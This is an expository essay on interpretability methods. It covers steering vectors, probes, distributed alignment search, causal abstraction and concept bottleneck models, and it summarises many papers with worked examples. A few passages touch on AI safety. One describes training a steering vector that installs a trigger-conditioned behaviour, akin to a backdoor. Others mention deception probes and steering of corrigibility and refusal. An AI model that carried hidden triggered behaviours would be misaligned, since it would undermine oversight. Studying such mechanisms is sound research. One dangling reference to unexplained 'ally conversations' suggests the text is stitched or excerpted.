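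### A steering vector that favours wrong answers

Yu and colleagues also tested steering, but only on Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers, using BBQ and SafetyBench questions on which the correct answer had more mass. They then added small multiples of this vector during new runs and measured the change in each answer's log-probability.

Whichever answer already had more mass, correct or wrong, gained more than the other. The same vector had this effect on both datasets, although it was built to point from wrong to correct.

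The vector therefore boosts whichever answer the model already rated more likely. In every conflict case, the wrong answer was ahead before steering, so the vector need not be turning correct answers into wrong ones. Anything that sharpened the model's existing output distribution, such as a lower sampling temperature, would produce the same pattern. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length would help show how much the effect depends on this particular direction.

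The source questions also matter. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, Yu and colleagues built one vector from 80 agreeing pairs and another from 80 conflicting pairs, always subtracting wrong from correct. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as u + g·v and u − g·v would if u were small. But the plot shows the two dimensions along which the data vary most, so it might not show a component that both vectors share. Adding the two vectors in the full space would be a better check, because the sum would be 2u if the gaps were equal and opposite.

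### Is answer mass the right name?

Yu and colleagues found a real pattern that carries over to new questions, so held-out accuracy doesn't expose the mistake in calling it "correctness". Their experiments leave it less clear what to call it instead. In the conflict pairs, the model ranks a wrong answer above the right one, often presumably because it hasn't learned which is right. If the network had a variable representing which answer is true, the labels in those cases would mark as positive the answer it represents as false, and a probe trained on them would be pushed backwards too. The results therefore separate mass from correctness according to an answer key, but not from correctness as the model represents it.

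Separating those two requires questions on which the model can recognize the correct answer but tends to give another. Von Klinski and colleagues created some by showing Llama 3.3 70B examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more likely than the correct one. The nine versions of earlier probes had AUCs between 0.399 and 1.000 on this test, and three scored at least 0.98. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained their own probe, which passed the test. A third of its training data came from prompts telling the model to answer incorrectly, and on those prompts the wrong answer received over 99% of the probability shared between the two candidates. The mass account could still hold if such probes track the mass an answer would have had without the unusual prompt.

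That reply doesn't work for *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which asked three models ordinary factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. In 7.2% of cases on average, no sampled answer was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet a linear probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The probe had learned mostly from questions that the model answered correctly by default, with less typical samples as the wrong answers, so the correct answers in its training data would usually also have been the more probable ones. It still picked up something beyond probability. When the probe had to choose among the sampled answers, however, its advantage was small. It was right on 23.7% of questions, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer.

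### Beyond listed answers

The reversal is also weaker when the model writes freely. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems step by step, sampling 128 solutions to each, and estimated mass by counting how often each final answer appeared. The probe trained on conflict was still usually right. It chose a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the probe trained on agreement, a difference of 15 problems. This test leaves less room for a reversal, since any choice is correct when all 128 solutions are correct. In a separate comparison on the same kind of problem, both probes for Gemma-3-4B beat the baseline.

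The three concepts are also less varied than you'd expect from their names. In each dataset, the positive label goes to the answer marked correct in the answer key, so the "safety" direction comes from choosing correct answers to questions about safety. It may have little to do with a direction for harmful requests. Mass isn't defined for a property such as grammatical tense, where there are no competing answers to a question.

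Probes can also track other nuisance variables. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often flagged sarcasm, statements by characters who could not know the truth, and deceptive lines that the model was only asked to repeat or translate, although none of these involved an intent to deceive.

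## Does successful steering show that the concept was there?

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the activations. If the output changes too, the later layers must respond to the added vector. This doesn't show that the vector represents the concept, or that the network had a variable for that concept before the researcher intervened.

### Two ways to build the vector

In the usual form of steering, the researcher replaces an activation h at one layer with

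h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A positive α should promote the concept and a negative α should suppress it. *STR* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate v from the statistics of activations from methods that optimise v for a behaviour.

The standard statistical method is the difference of means from the honesty example. It calculates the vector v from labelled activations without using the model's output, so if adding v makes replies more honest, v has passed a test it could have failed.

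Optimisation starts from the output. The researcher freezes the network's weights, picks a target behaviour, and adjusts v by gradient descent until the network produces it. Success on the training prompts then shows little more than that the optimiser worked. To see why this doesn't require a concept, take a single score m, such as the log-probability of an honest reply minus that of a dishonest one, and let g be its gradient with respect to h. For a small vector,

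change in m ≈ α g · v

Starting from v = 0, gradient descent first moves the steering vector v along g, the direction to which m is most sensitive, whether or not ordinary text ever moves the activation that way. The vector might raise m by redirecting attention or by favouring certain words, and either would satisfy the training objective.

Successful steering doesn't identify v either. Adding any vector perpendicular to g to v leaves g · v unchanged, and if an activation has 4,096 numbers, those vectors span 4,095 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the same argument to the scores of all possible next words. If J is the matrix of their derivatives, adding a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 changes none of the scores, to a first approximation. This leaves less freedom, because v₀ must leave every word's score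 unchanged on every prompt.

Their experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. They steered two models on five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to v. The trait scores changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, which they consider negligible. But a vector of length 1 may be small compared with v. They also compared two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 and found that they produced similar scores. This result is informative only if both vectors moved sentiment away from its unsteered level, since two vectors that had no effect would also produce similar scores.

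### What an optimised vector can force

In an extreme case from work on compressing text, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*) trained one input vector per text so that a frozen Llama-3.1-8B would predict that text. A single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words) of prose, with at least 99% of them correct, and for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model presumably had no concept for that particular list of random words, so the trained vector must have produced it in some other way.

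Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required the model to reproduce the text exactly without that help, and it still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average. When they placed a vector that reproduces a text before multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell moderately, but when the model had to write out its answers, it lost almost all of its ability. Equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly perpendicular to each other. Tarasov and colleagues attribute the exact reproduction to "brittle steering" rather than to meaning that the model can use elsewhere.

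An honesty vector has to meet a stricter test, because it must work on many prompts, including new ones. This rules out vectors that work on only one text, but the vector could still work for some reason other than the model having a concept of honesty.

### Learned vectors that disagree

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on tasks where the model must infer something that the training examples never name. In one task, a codename such as "City 12345" stands for a real city, and the examples give its distance and direction from other cities. The model must then identify the city and answer other questions about it. In another, the codename stands for a numerical function, the examples give inputs and outputs, and the model must then describe the function. In Gemma 3 12B, adding one vector at the codename worked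 at least as well on these tests as fine-tuning with a small set of extra weights.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept and that training finds a vector pointing towards it. The tests offer some support, because the vector led the model to produce the city's name even though the training objective didn't require it. A vector that only forced the right distances would not be expected to do this. The base model must at least have contained information about the city before the vector was trained.

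But the learned vectors don't look like the concept's own direction. For a function, the obvious candidate for that direction is the average activation on its real name minus the activation on its codename. The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with these candidates, and it was no higher when the vector and the candidate stood for the same function. Five training runs for one function, differing only in random seed, also gave vectors with low similarity to each other, so none of the five can be called *the* direction for that function.

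Two steering vectors with low cosine similarity might still share a component that contributes to their effect. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a common component that accounts for 15% of each vector's squared length and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is only 0.15, yet the common component could produce the whole effect. Removing it from both vectors and steering again would test this.

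In another of their tasks, steering installed a behaviour. The training examples paired risky choices with prompts that contained a trigger and safe choices with prompts that didn't. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, and the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes where the last token attends. When they restored the original attention queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The rule came from training the vector, so the vector's success is not evidence that Gemma already had the rule. It would also be wrong to call it a "risk vector", because it leads to safe choices when the trigger is absent.

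### Vectors that push the wrong way

A difference-of-means vector isn't fitted to the output, but adding it can have the opposite effect from the one its labels suggest. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found that texts showing a concept can score higher along a vector even though adding that vector makes the concept rarer. They worked mainly with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and computed a separate difference-of-means vector for each head.

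They define an inverted steering vector by three conditions, with thresholds that the researcher sets:

- The vector separates texts with the concept from texts without it, with a high AUC.
- The highest average concept score at any negative α exceeds the lowest at any positive α by a large margin. Only strengths that leave the output intact count.
- The concept score falls consistently as α rises, as measured by a rank correlation near −1.

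A regular steering vector meets the same conditions with the signs of the effects reversed.

Torop and colleagues looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness. They found examples in all 15 combinations. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97 and a rank correlation of −1. For Gemma they also counted the vectors with a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction:

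| Gemma 3 12B | Candidates | Inverted, effect ≥ 0.1 | Inverted, ≥ 0.3 | Inverted, ≥ 0.5 | Regular, effect ≥ 0.1 | Regular, ≥ 0.3 | Regular, ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 42 | 21 | 95 | 52 | 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

The candidates are all the heads or layers with an AUC of at least 0.85 for a concept (0.8 for truthfulness), totalled over the five concepts. At the lowest threshold, 16% of the candidate heads were inverted and 18% were regular. The other two-thirds had no effect large and consistent enough to count. A high AUC is therefore a poor predictor of which way a head will steer, or whether it will steer at all. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, similarly found that separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success. Inversion was much rarer among the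 candidate layer outputs, where the honesty vector would be applied.

A head can detect a concept and also work against it. Let c be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose one head outputs c, other heads supply a total of 3c, and later layers subtract the first head's output from that total to set the strength of the behaviour. The strength is normally 2c, so it and the first head's output are both higher when the concept is present. But adding 1 to the first head's output lowers the strength by 1.

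Adding a head's own vector always raises that head's concept score, because v · (h + αv) = v · h + α‖v‖². Torop and colleagues found that in later heads that also detect the concept, regular vectors tended to raise the score and inverted vectors tended to lower it. The average response of these later heads, which they call the spoof score, distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91, before the model had written any of its answer. They present this as a way to diagnose inversion, not as an explanation of its cause.

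The diagnosis is useful in practice. Inference-Time Intervention, a well-known method, steers the heads with the highest AUCs, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for heads with negative spoof scores and compared the two approaches on free text graded by another language model. They tested both promoting and suppressing the concept in each of the 15 combinations. Reversing signs helped in 27 of the 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. Better control of the output does not establish what the heads represent.

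### Letters or meanings

A steering vector can also shift a model's outputs in the intended direction without acting through the intended concept. For example, Yu and colleagues' vector for correct answers boosted whichever answer the model already preferred. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found another example by changing the letters in multiple-choice questions.

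The researchers used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They labelled these classes A, B and C respectively, and built difference-of-means vectors that each pointed from one class to another. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Steering with a vector towards "expected" should push the model towards the new letter for "expected" if the vector represents that meaning, but still towards C if it represents the letter.

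The table gives the change in the target's log-probability relative to that of the class the vector points away from, averaged across four models. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
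| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old letter outweighs the meaning in every changed test, but the meaning also seems to have some effect. Suppose that each vector raises its target letter as much as it lowers the other letter, and leaves the third unchanged. If only letters mattered, the shift towards the meaning would average 0 in the three tests that exchange two classes and about −1.5 in the two that move all three. The measured shifts are higher in four of these five tests and almost equal in the fifth. If the effects of the letter and the meaning are additive, the letter contributes about 3.6 and the meaning about 1.0.

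Gao and colleagues also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and rearranged the list. A vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3 wherever that option appeared in the list, though the effect was weaker. Qwen was an exception in this larger set of tests, because its choices depended more on the options' meaning than on their labels.

The timing of the measurement helps explain the letter effect. Gao and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the options. In the "expected" examples, the model was often about to write C, so the difference of means included preparation to write that letter. In the nuisance-variable formula, the letter's gap between the groups was large. When the researchers built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%.

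They then identified the few directions that most affect the letters' scores and split each vector into the part along those directions and the rest. The part along them had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. A vector of the same length made directly from the gradients of the letters' scores had almost twice the effect of the original. The difference of means had therefore worked largely through directions that an optimiser could have found.

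The letter effect isn't universal. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the average effect followed the meaning in all five changed tests. On MNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related, the effect followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen. Results can also differ between multiple choice and free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models and found that the refusal vector greatly raised multiple-choice scores without increasing refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice but made free text more sycophantic. Torop and colleagues' counts for Gemma also came from answer letters, so they would be worth repeating with changed letters.

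### A direction older than the behaviour

Steering can provide good evidence that a direction predates a behaviour if the vector comes from a network that doesn't yet have the behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't backtrack, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning-tuned version that does.

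1. They collected 300 pieces of reasoning from the tuned model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked.
2. They ran the same texts through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.
3. They subtracted the overall average activation from the average at those positions.
4. They added the resulting vector to the tuned model's activations as it wrote.

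The vector made the tuned model backtrack more, and it worked about as well as one built from the tuned model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack.

Tuning cannot have put this direction into the base model, because the calculation used only the base model's activations. Ward and colleagues also averaged activations instead of optimising the vector, although they chose the token positions by how well the vectors steered. When they passed the vector through the model's output layer, it did not favour words like "wait", which is evidence against the trivial explanation that it directly raises the probability of such words.

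The representation that existed before tuning is still narrower than a concept of backtracking. The direction could represent something like doubt, which may be more common in text shortly before a backtrack, or the start of a sentence, where the chosen positions usually fall. It is active through much of the text and does poorly as a probe for backtracking, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the tuned model uses. They conclude that tuning put an existing representation to a new use. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, but it does show that the direction and the behaviour have separate origins.

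### Beating a random direction

A large enough disturbance to the activations, in any direction, might change the output. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made the tuned model write "Wait" noticeably more often. Researchers therefore compare their steering vector with a random one of the same length.

This control is easy to pass. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, such as the gradient g. For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.1 to g would have about six times the effect of a typical random vector, despite being 84 degrees away from g. An optimised vector should pass, but a vector for obedience or for the letter C should too, so passing doesn't show that the researcher has named the vector correctly.

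Random vectors can also change a model's output. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes relationships between characters, and used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote 100 stories per condition. At one of the higher strengths, adding the vector raised the share of social events by 17.13 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36 points. A random vector of the same length lowered it by 6.58 points.

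The choice of baseline therefore affects which intervention appears stronger. Relative to the random vector, adding the probe's vector had an effect of 23.70 points, and subtracting it had an effect of 17.78. If the random vector's effect reflects general disruption, about a quarter of the drop from subtracting the probe's vector might have the same cause. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that one random direction is a limited control. Their significance tests compare stories, so they don't show how the probe's vector would rank among many random directions. If it were just another random direction, it would have a larger effect than one other random direction half the time, and a larger effect than all of 19 others one time in 20.

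The steering vector moved each activation by 16 times the standard deviation that Jung and colleagues had measured along the probe's direction. At a quarter of that strength or less, neither adding nor subtracting the vector had a statistically significant effect compared with no steering. The result shows how the model responds to unusually large changes along this direction, but Jung and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the direction when it writes normally. Gemma 4 31B had the best probes of the four models they studied, yet steering it in either direction reduced social events at higher strengths and badly damaged many of the stories.

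Comparing the vector with others built in the same way from different labels is a harder test than comparing it with random directions, because those vectors also come from real differences between texts. Ward and colleagues built vectors for steps of deduction and for setting up the problem, and the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than either. The honesty researcher could build a comparison vector from obedient and disobedient replies that are equally honest. If that vector made the model's replies as truthful as the honesty vector did, the original experiment would no longer be evidence for an honesty direction.

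## Can a flexible method find any structure in any network?

Researchers can test a hypothesis about the steps of a network's computation by writing a short algorithm that would solve the task, naming its intermediate variables, and checking whether the network works the same way. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

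The researcher chooses the variables, and a fitting procedure then searches the network for parts that match them. How much a perfect match proves depends on what the procedure is allowed to do.

### Swapping one variable

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) and tested it on a small network trained to compare four items, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. A natural hypothesis is that the network computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results.

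To test this, the researcher takes a base input and a source input and swaps one variable between them:

| | Items | w = x | y = z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source | D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's value for w = x | | false | false | true |

The algorithm's answer after the swap is "true", although the answer to each input alone is "false". A network that merely copied the source's answer would therefore fail. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network:

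1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer, h_base and h_source.
2. Multiply each by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles.
3. In R·h_base, replace the coordinates reserved for "w = x" with those from R·h_source.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R, let the later layers run, and check whether the output is "true".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent to maximize this accuracy, using the algorithm's answers as labels.

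The change of coordinates is there for a good reason. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It turns the inputs, coded as 0 or 1, into two neurons,

h = (0.94p − 0.34q, 0.34p + 0.94q)

and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives h = (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives h = (0.60, 1.28). Copying p from the second input into the first should change the answer to "true". But copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". The activation is just the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back separates p from q, and swapping p there gives a total of 1.88, which is "true". A search limited to single neurons would have missed both variables.

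DAS reached 100% on the equality task and on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The algorithm for the language model had a variable for whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split the representation DAS found for this variable into separate representations of the two words, so calling it a representation of the relation would have been a mistake despite the perfect score. They found no such split in the equality network.

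### Any algorithm fits

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require R to be a matrix. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may use any invertible map. They proved that some map will then make every swap agree with the algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
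- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer and for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The algorithm must solve the task too, but its intermediate steps can be anything. The theorem covers swaps that use values some input could produce, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

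The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that different inputs always give different activations. An activation then identifies its input, and so also every value the algorithm would compute from that input. Only countably many activations occur, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each activation a unique number in *every* coordinate. The researcher can then look up whether w = x from the number in whichever coordinate is reserved for "w = x".

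A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may not match any input. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the spare one identifies the base, so together they determine the answer the algorithm would give. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give this answer. Small changes to that activation don't change the answer, so uncountably many activations give it. The inverse map sends the new combination to one of these activations that is not already assigned to another combination. Sutter and colleagues repeat this for every combination, layer by layer.

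For the swap in the table, the map only has to produce an activation that makes the network output "true". This can happen even if the network never compared w with x. The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network just outputs them.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

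### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from data. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps built from invertible neural networks. They worked mainly on the equality task, but also tested language models on indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave the keys to" with "Ana". The hypothesised algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

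The experiments used four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. But with nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. The two smallest scored lower after training. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. If both sentences name the giver first, for example, the swap shouldn't change the correct answer to the base sentence. The untrained network gives that answer after the swap, although it can't do the task without the map, so the map must be supplying the missing computation.

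On the equality task, with linear maps, the two comparisons appeared easy to find in the early layers of a trained network and much harder in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. A researcher who had used linear maps to locate the variables would therefore have to justify that choice of map before defending the location. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%.

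For one algorithm, whose single variable copies the first item, w, no map did much better than 50%. With 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map could match over 99% of those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was probably too small for the complicated function in the proof. So in practice a flexible method can't find every structure, although it can find far too many.

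The test sentences were new, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the perfect scores, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned something about particular names, much as probes can memorise particular words. It is encouraging that a fairly simple change to the test separated the trained network from the random one.

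### Linear maps can mislead too

Using linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover, doesn't by itself solve the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown that swapping activations along a single direction can change a model's answer even at a layer that plays no part in producing it.

A network with two numbers in its activation is enough to show how. Later layers ignore the first number and add the second to a score. The rest of the network contributes 0.5 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and the sign of the total decides the answer. The researcher runs prompt B and patches its activation, which means replacing all or part of it with the activation from prompt A. For a direction v of length 1,

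h′ = h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

| | First number (ignored) | Second number (used) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B with A's whole activation | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B patched along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B patched along (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

Copying the whole activation from A has no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives exactly the score for prompt A, as if the researcher had found the variable that distinguishes the prompts. The prompts differ only in the first number, which doesn't affect the score. The second number does affect it but is 0 on both prompts, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. Patching along the diagonal turns the difference in the first number into a change in the second, producing the activation (0, 1), which occurs on neither prompt. DAS would readily select this direction, because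 its training rewards swaps that change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, again in indirect object identification. Using DAS, they found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names in one of the model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. On their measure of how far a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, patching the direction scored 46.7%, while patching the whole layer scored −8%. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. This direction passed their checks against what was already known about how the model does the task, so DAS can succeed.

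In the last three rows of the table, patching along the two diagonals changes the score for B by +1 and −1. These add up to zero, which is also the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction.

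On CausalGym, a benchmark for interpretability methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this kind of excess to the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger effects. They replaced it with one that aims to match the effect of changing the entire input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect of DAS at the last activation before the output from far above that target to close to it, with no change to the networks. Interchange-intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it only records which answer scores highest.

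### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, replied to Makelov and colleagues. They argue that reasonable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found come from how that team trained and evaluated its directions. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

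The small example gives this reply some support. If we use the two diagonals as coordinates instead of the original two numbers, prompt A has 0.71 on both, prompt B has −0.71 on both, and the later layers respond to the difference between the two coordinates. In this description, both coordinates distinguish the prompts and their effects cancel, so neither is dormant or disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this second description, but they argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two parts of a network that communicate a feature. They find it implausible that all these layers contain real variables that cancel perfectly. No experiment on this layer could decide between the two descriptions, because they predict the same result for every possible patch. On either description, however, the layer doesn't contribute to the normal difference between the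 two answers, so a researcher who reported finding the source of that difference there would be wrong.

### Is the structure there to be found?

One solution is to allow only linear maps. The best argument for this is that a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the network can immediately use a variable that is linearly readable. A more elaborate map may do more computation than the network's remaining layers do. The Pythia results fit this argument. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even thousands of steps before the model began to learn the task.

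But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Some networks appear to store information nonlinearly, and the method would miss it, as a linear probe would. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say that they cannot formally justify this. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. The directions that Makelov and colleagues criticise are also linear.

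Another option is to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. As the largest Pythia model trained, maps with only one or two layers eventually reached 100% accuracy too. The same maps were available throughout training, so the drop in the complexity needed must reflect a change in the network. Reporting accuracy at each level of complexity seems better than reporting a single score, but it leaves open how to choose between, for example, a linear map with 85% accuracy and a two-layer map with 100%. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it. The answer could also depend on whether one measures complexity by layers, by width or by the amount of training data needed.

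Joshi and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct structure. In their view, what anyone can discover about it depends on the available interactions. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Explanations that cannot be distinguished by any available interaction form an equivalence class, and the evidence can identify only the class. For example, truth and the prescribed answer always agreed in Jayabahu's ally conversations, so those conversations alone could not separate the two.

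This is close to structuralism in the philosophy of science, which holds that we can know the relations between things but not necessarily the things themselves. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for example, describe the same geometry, and neither is the true one. On this view, the disagreement over the two-number network is partly about the choice of coordinates. The view also explains why changing the names was so informative, since this new interaction separated two networks that had looked the same.

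A drawback of this view is that someone must decide which interactions to allow. If they allow swaps through arbitrary maps, every algorithm that solves the task ends up in the same class, and the theorem's problem returns. People also often want to know whether a model has a particular concept, such as honesty, and this view doesn't answer that. They learn only which descriptions of the model are equivalent under the tests so far, which may not satisfy them.

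A more practical response is to judge an explanation by whether it is useful. Nanda and colleagues argued for this in 2025, proposing that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their real goal. If a supposed honesty direction detects lies that other methods miss, it is useful whatever it represents. Constructive empiricism is a philosophical precedent, since it requires a theory to predict what we can observe but not to be true of what we can't. Judging explanations by their usefulness also avoids rewarding those that score well only on internal measures such as interchange-intervention accuracy.

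Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it still works outside the test. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Testing on more varied data seems like a reasonable remedy, but to choose the variations, researchers need some idea of what the method might be relying on. The maps for the untrained Pythia models passed the test on new sentences, and they would have looked useful to anyone who hadn't thought to change the names.

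## Do concept bottlenecks hold the concepts they are named after?

A concept bottleneck model is trained to represent named concepts in specific units, so its builder doesn't need to search the finished network for them. It still matters whether a unit named "wing colour" represents wing colour and nothing else.

### Training the bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned ordinary image classifiers into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. An encoder g turns an image x into concept scores, and a classifier f computes the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). One of the paper's two datasets has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the wings are black. The other has knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and the task is to grade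 arthritis.

They compared three training schemes:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concept labels from the images, while f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: g and f learn together by minimising one loss, summed over the training images:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_Y is the error on the species y, L_C is the error on concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

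The joint model, with λ = 0.01, misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got about 97% of the concept labels right, compared with about 91% for linear probes on the ordinary network, so the bottleneck made the concepts easier to read.

These figures are weaker evidence about wing colour than they seem, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A unit could get that label right by recognising a crow from its beak. The unit would then be a mislabelled variable, and none of the three schemes would prevent this.

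### How a score can carry a code

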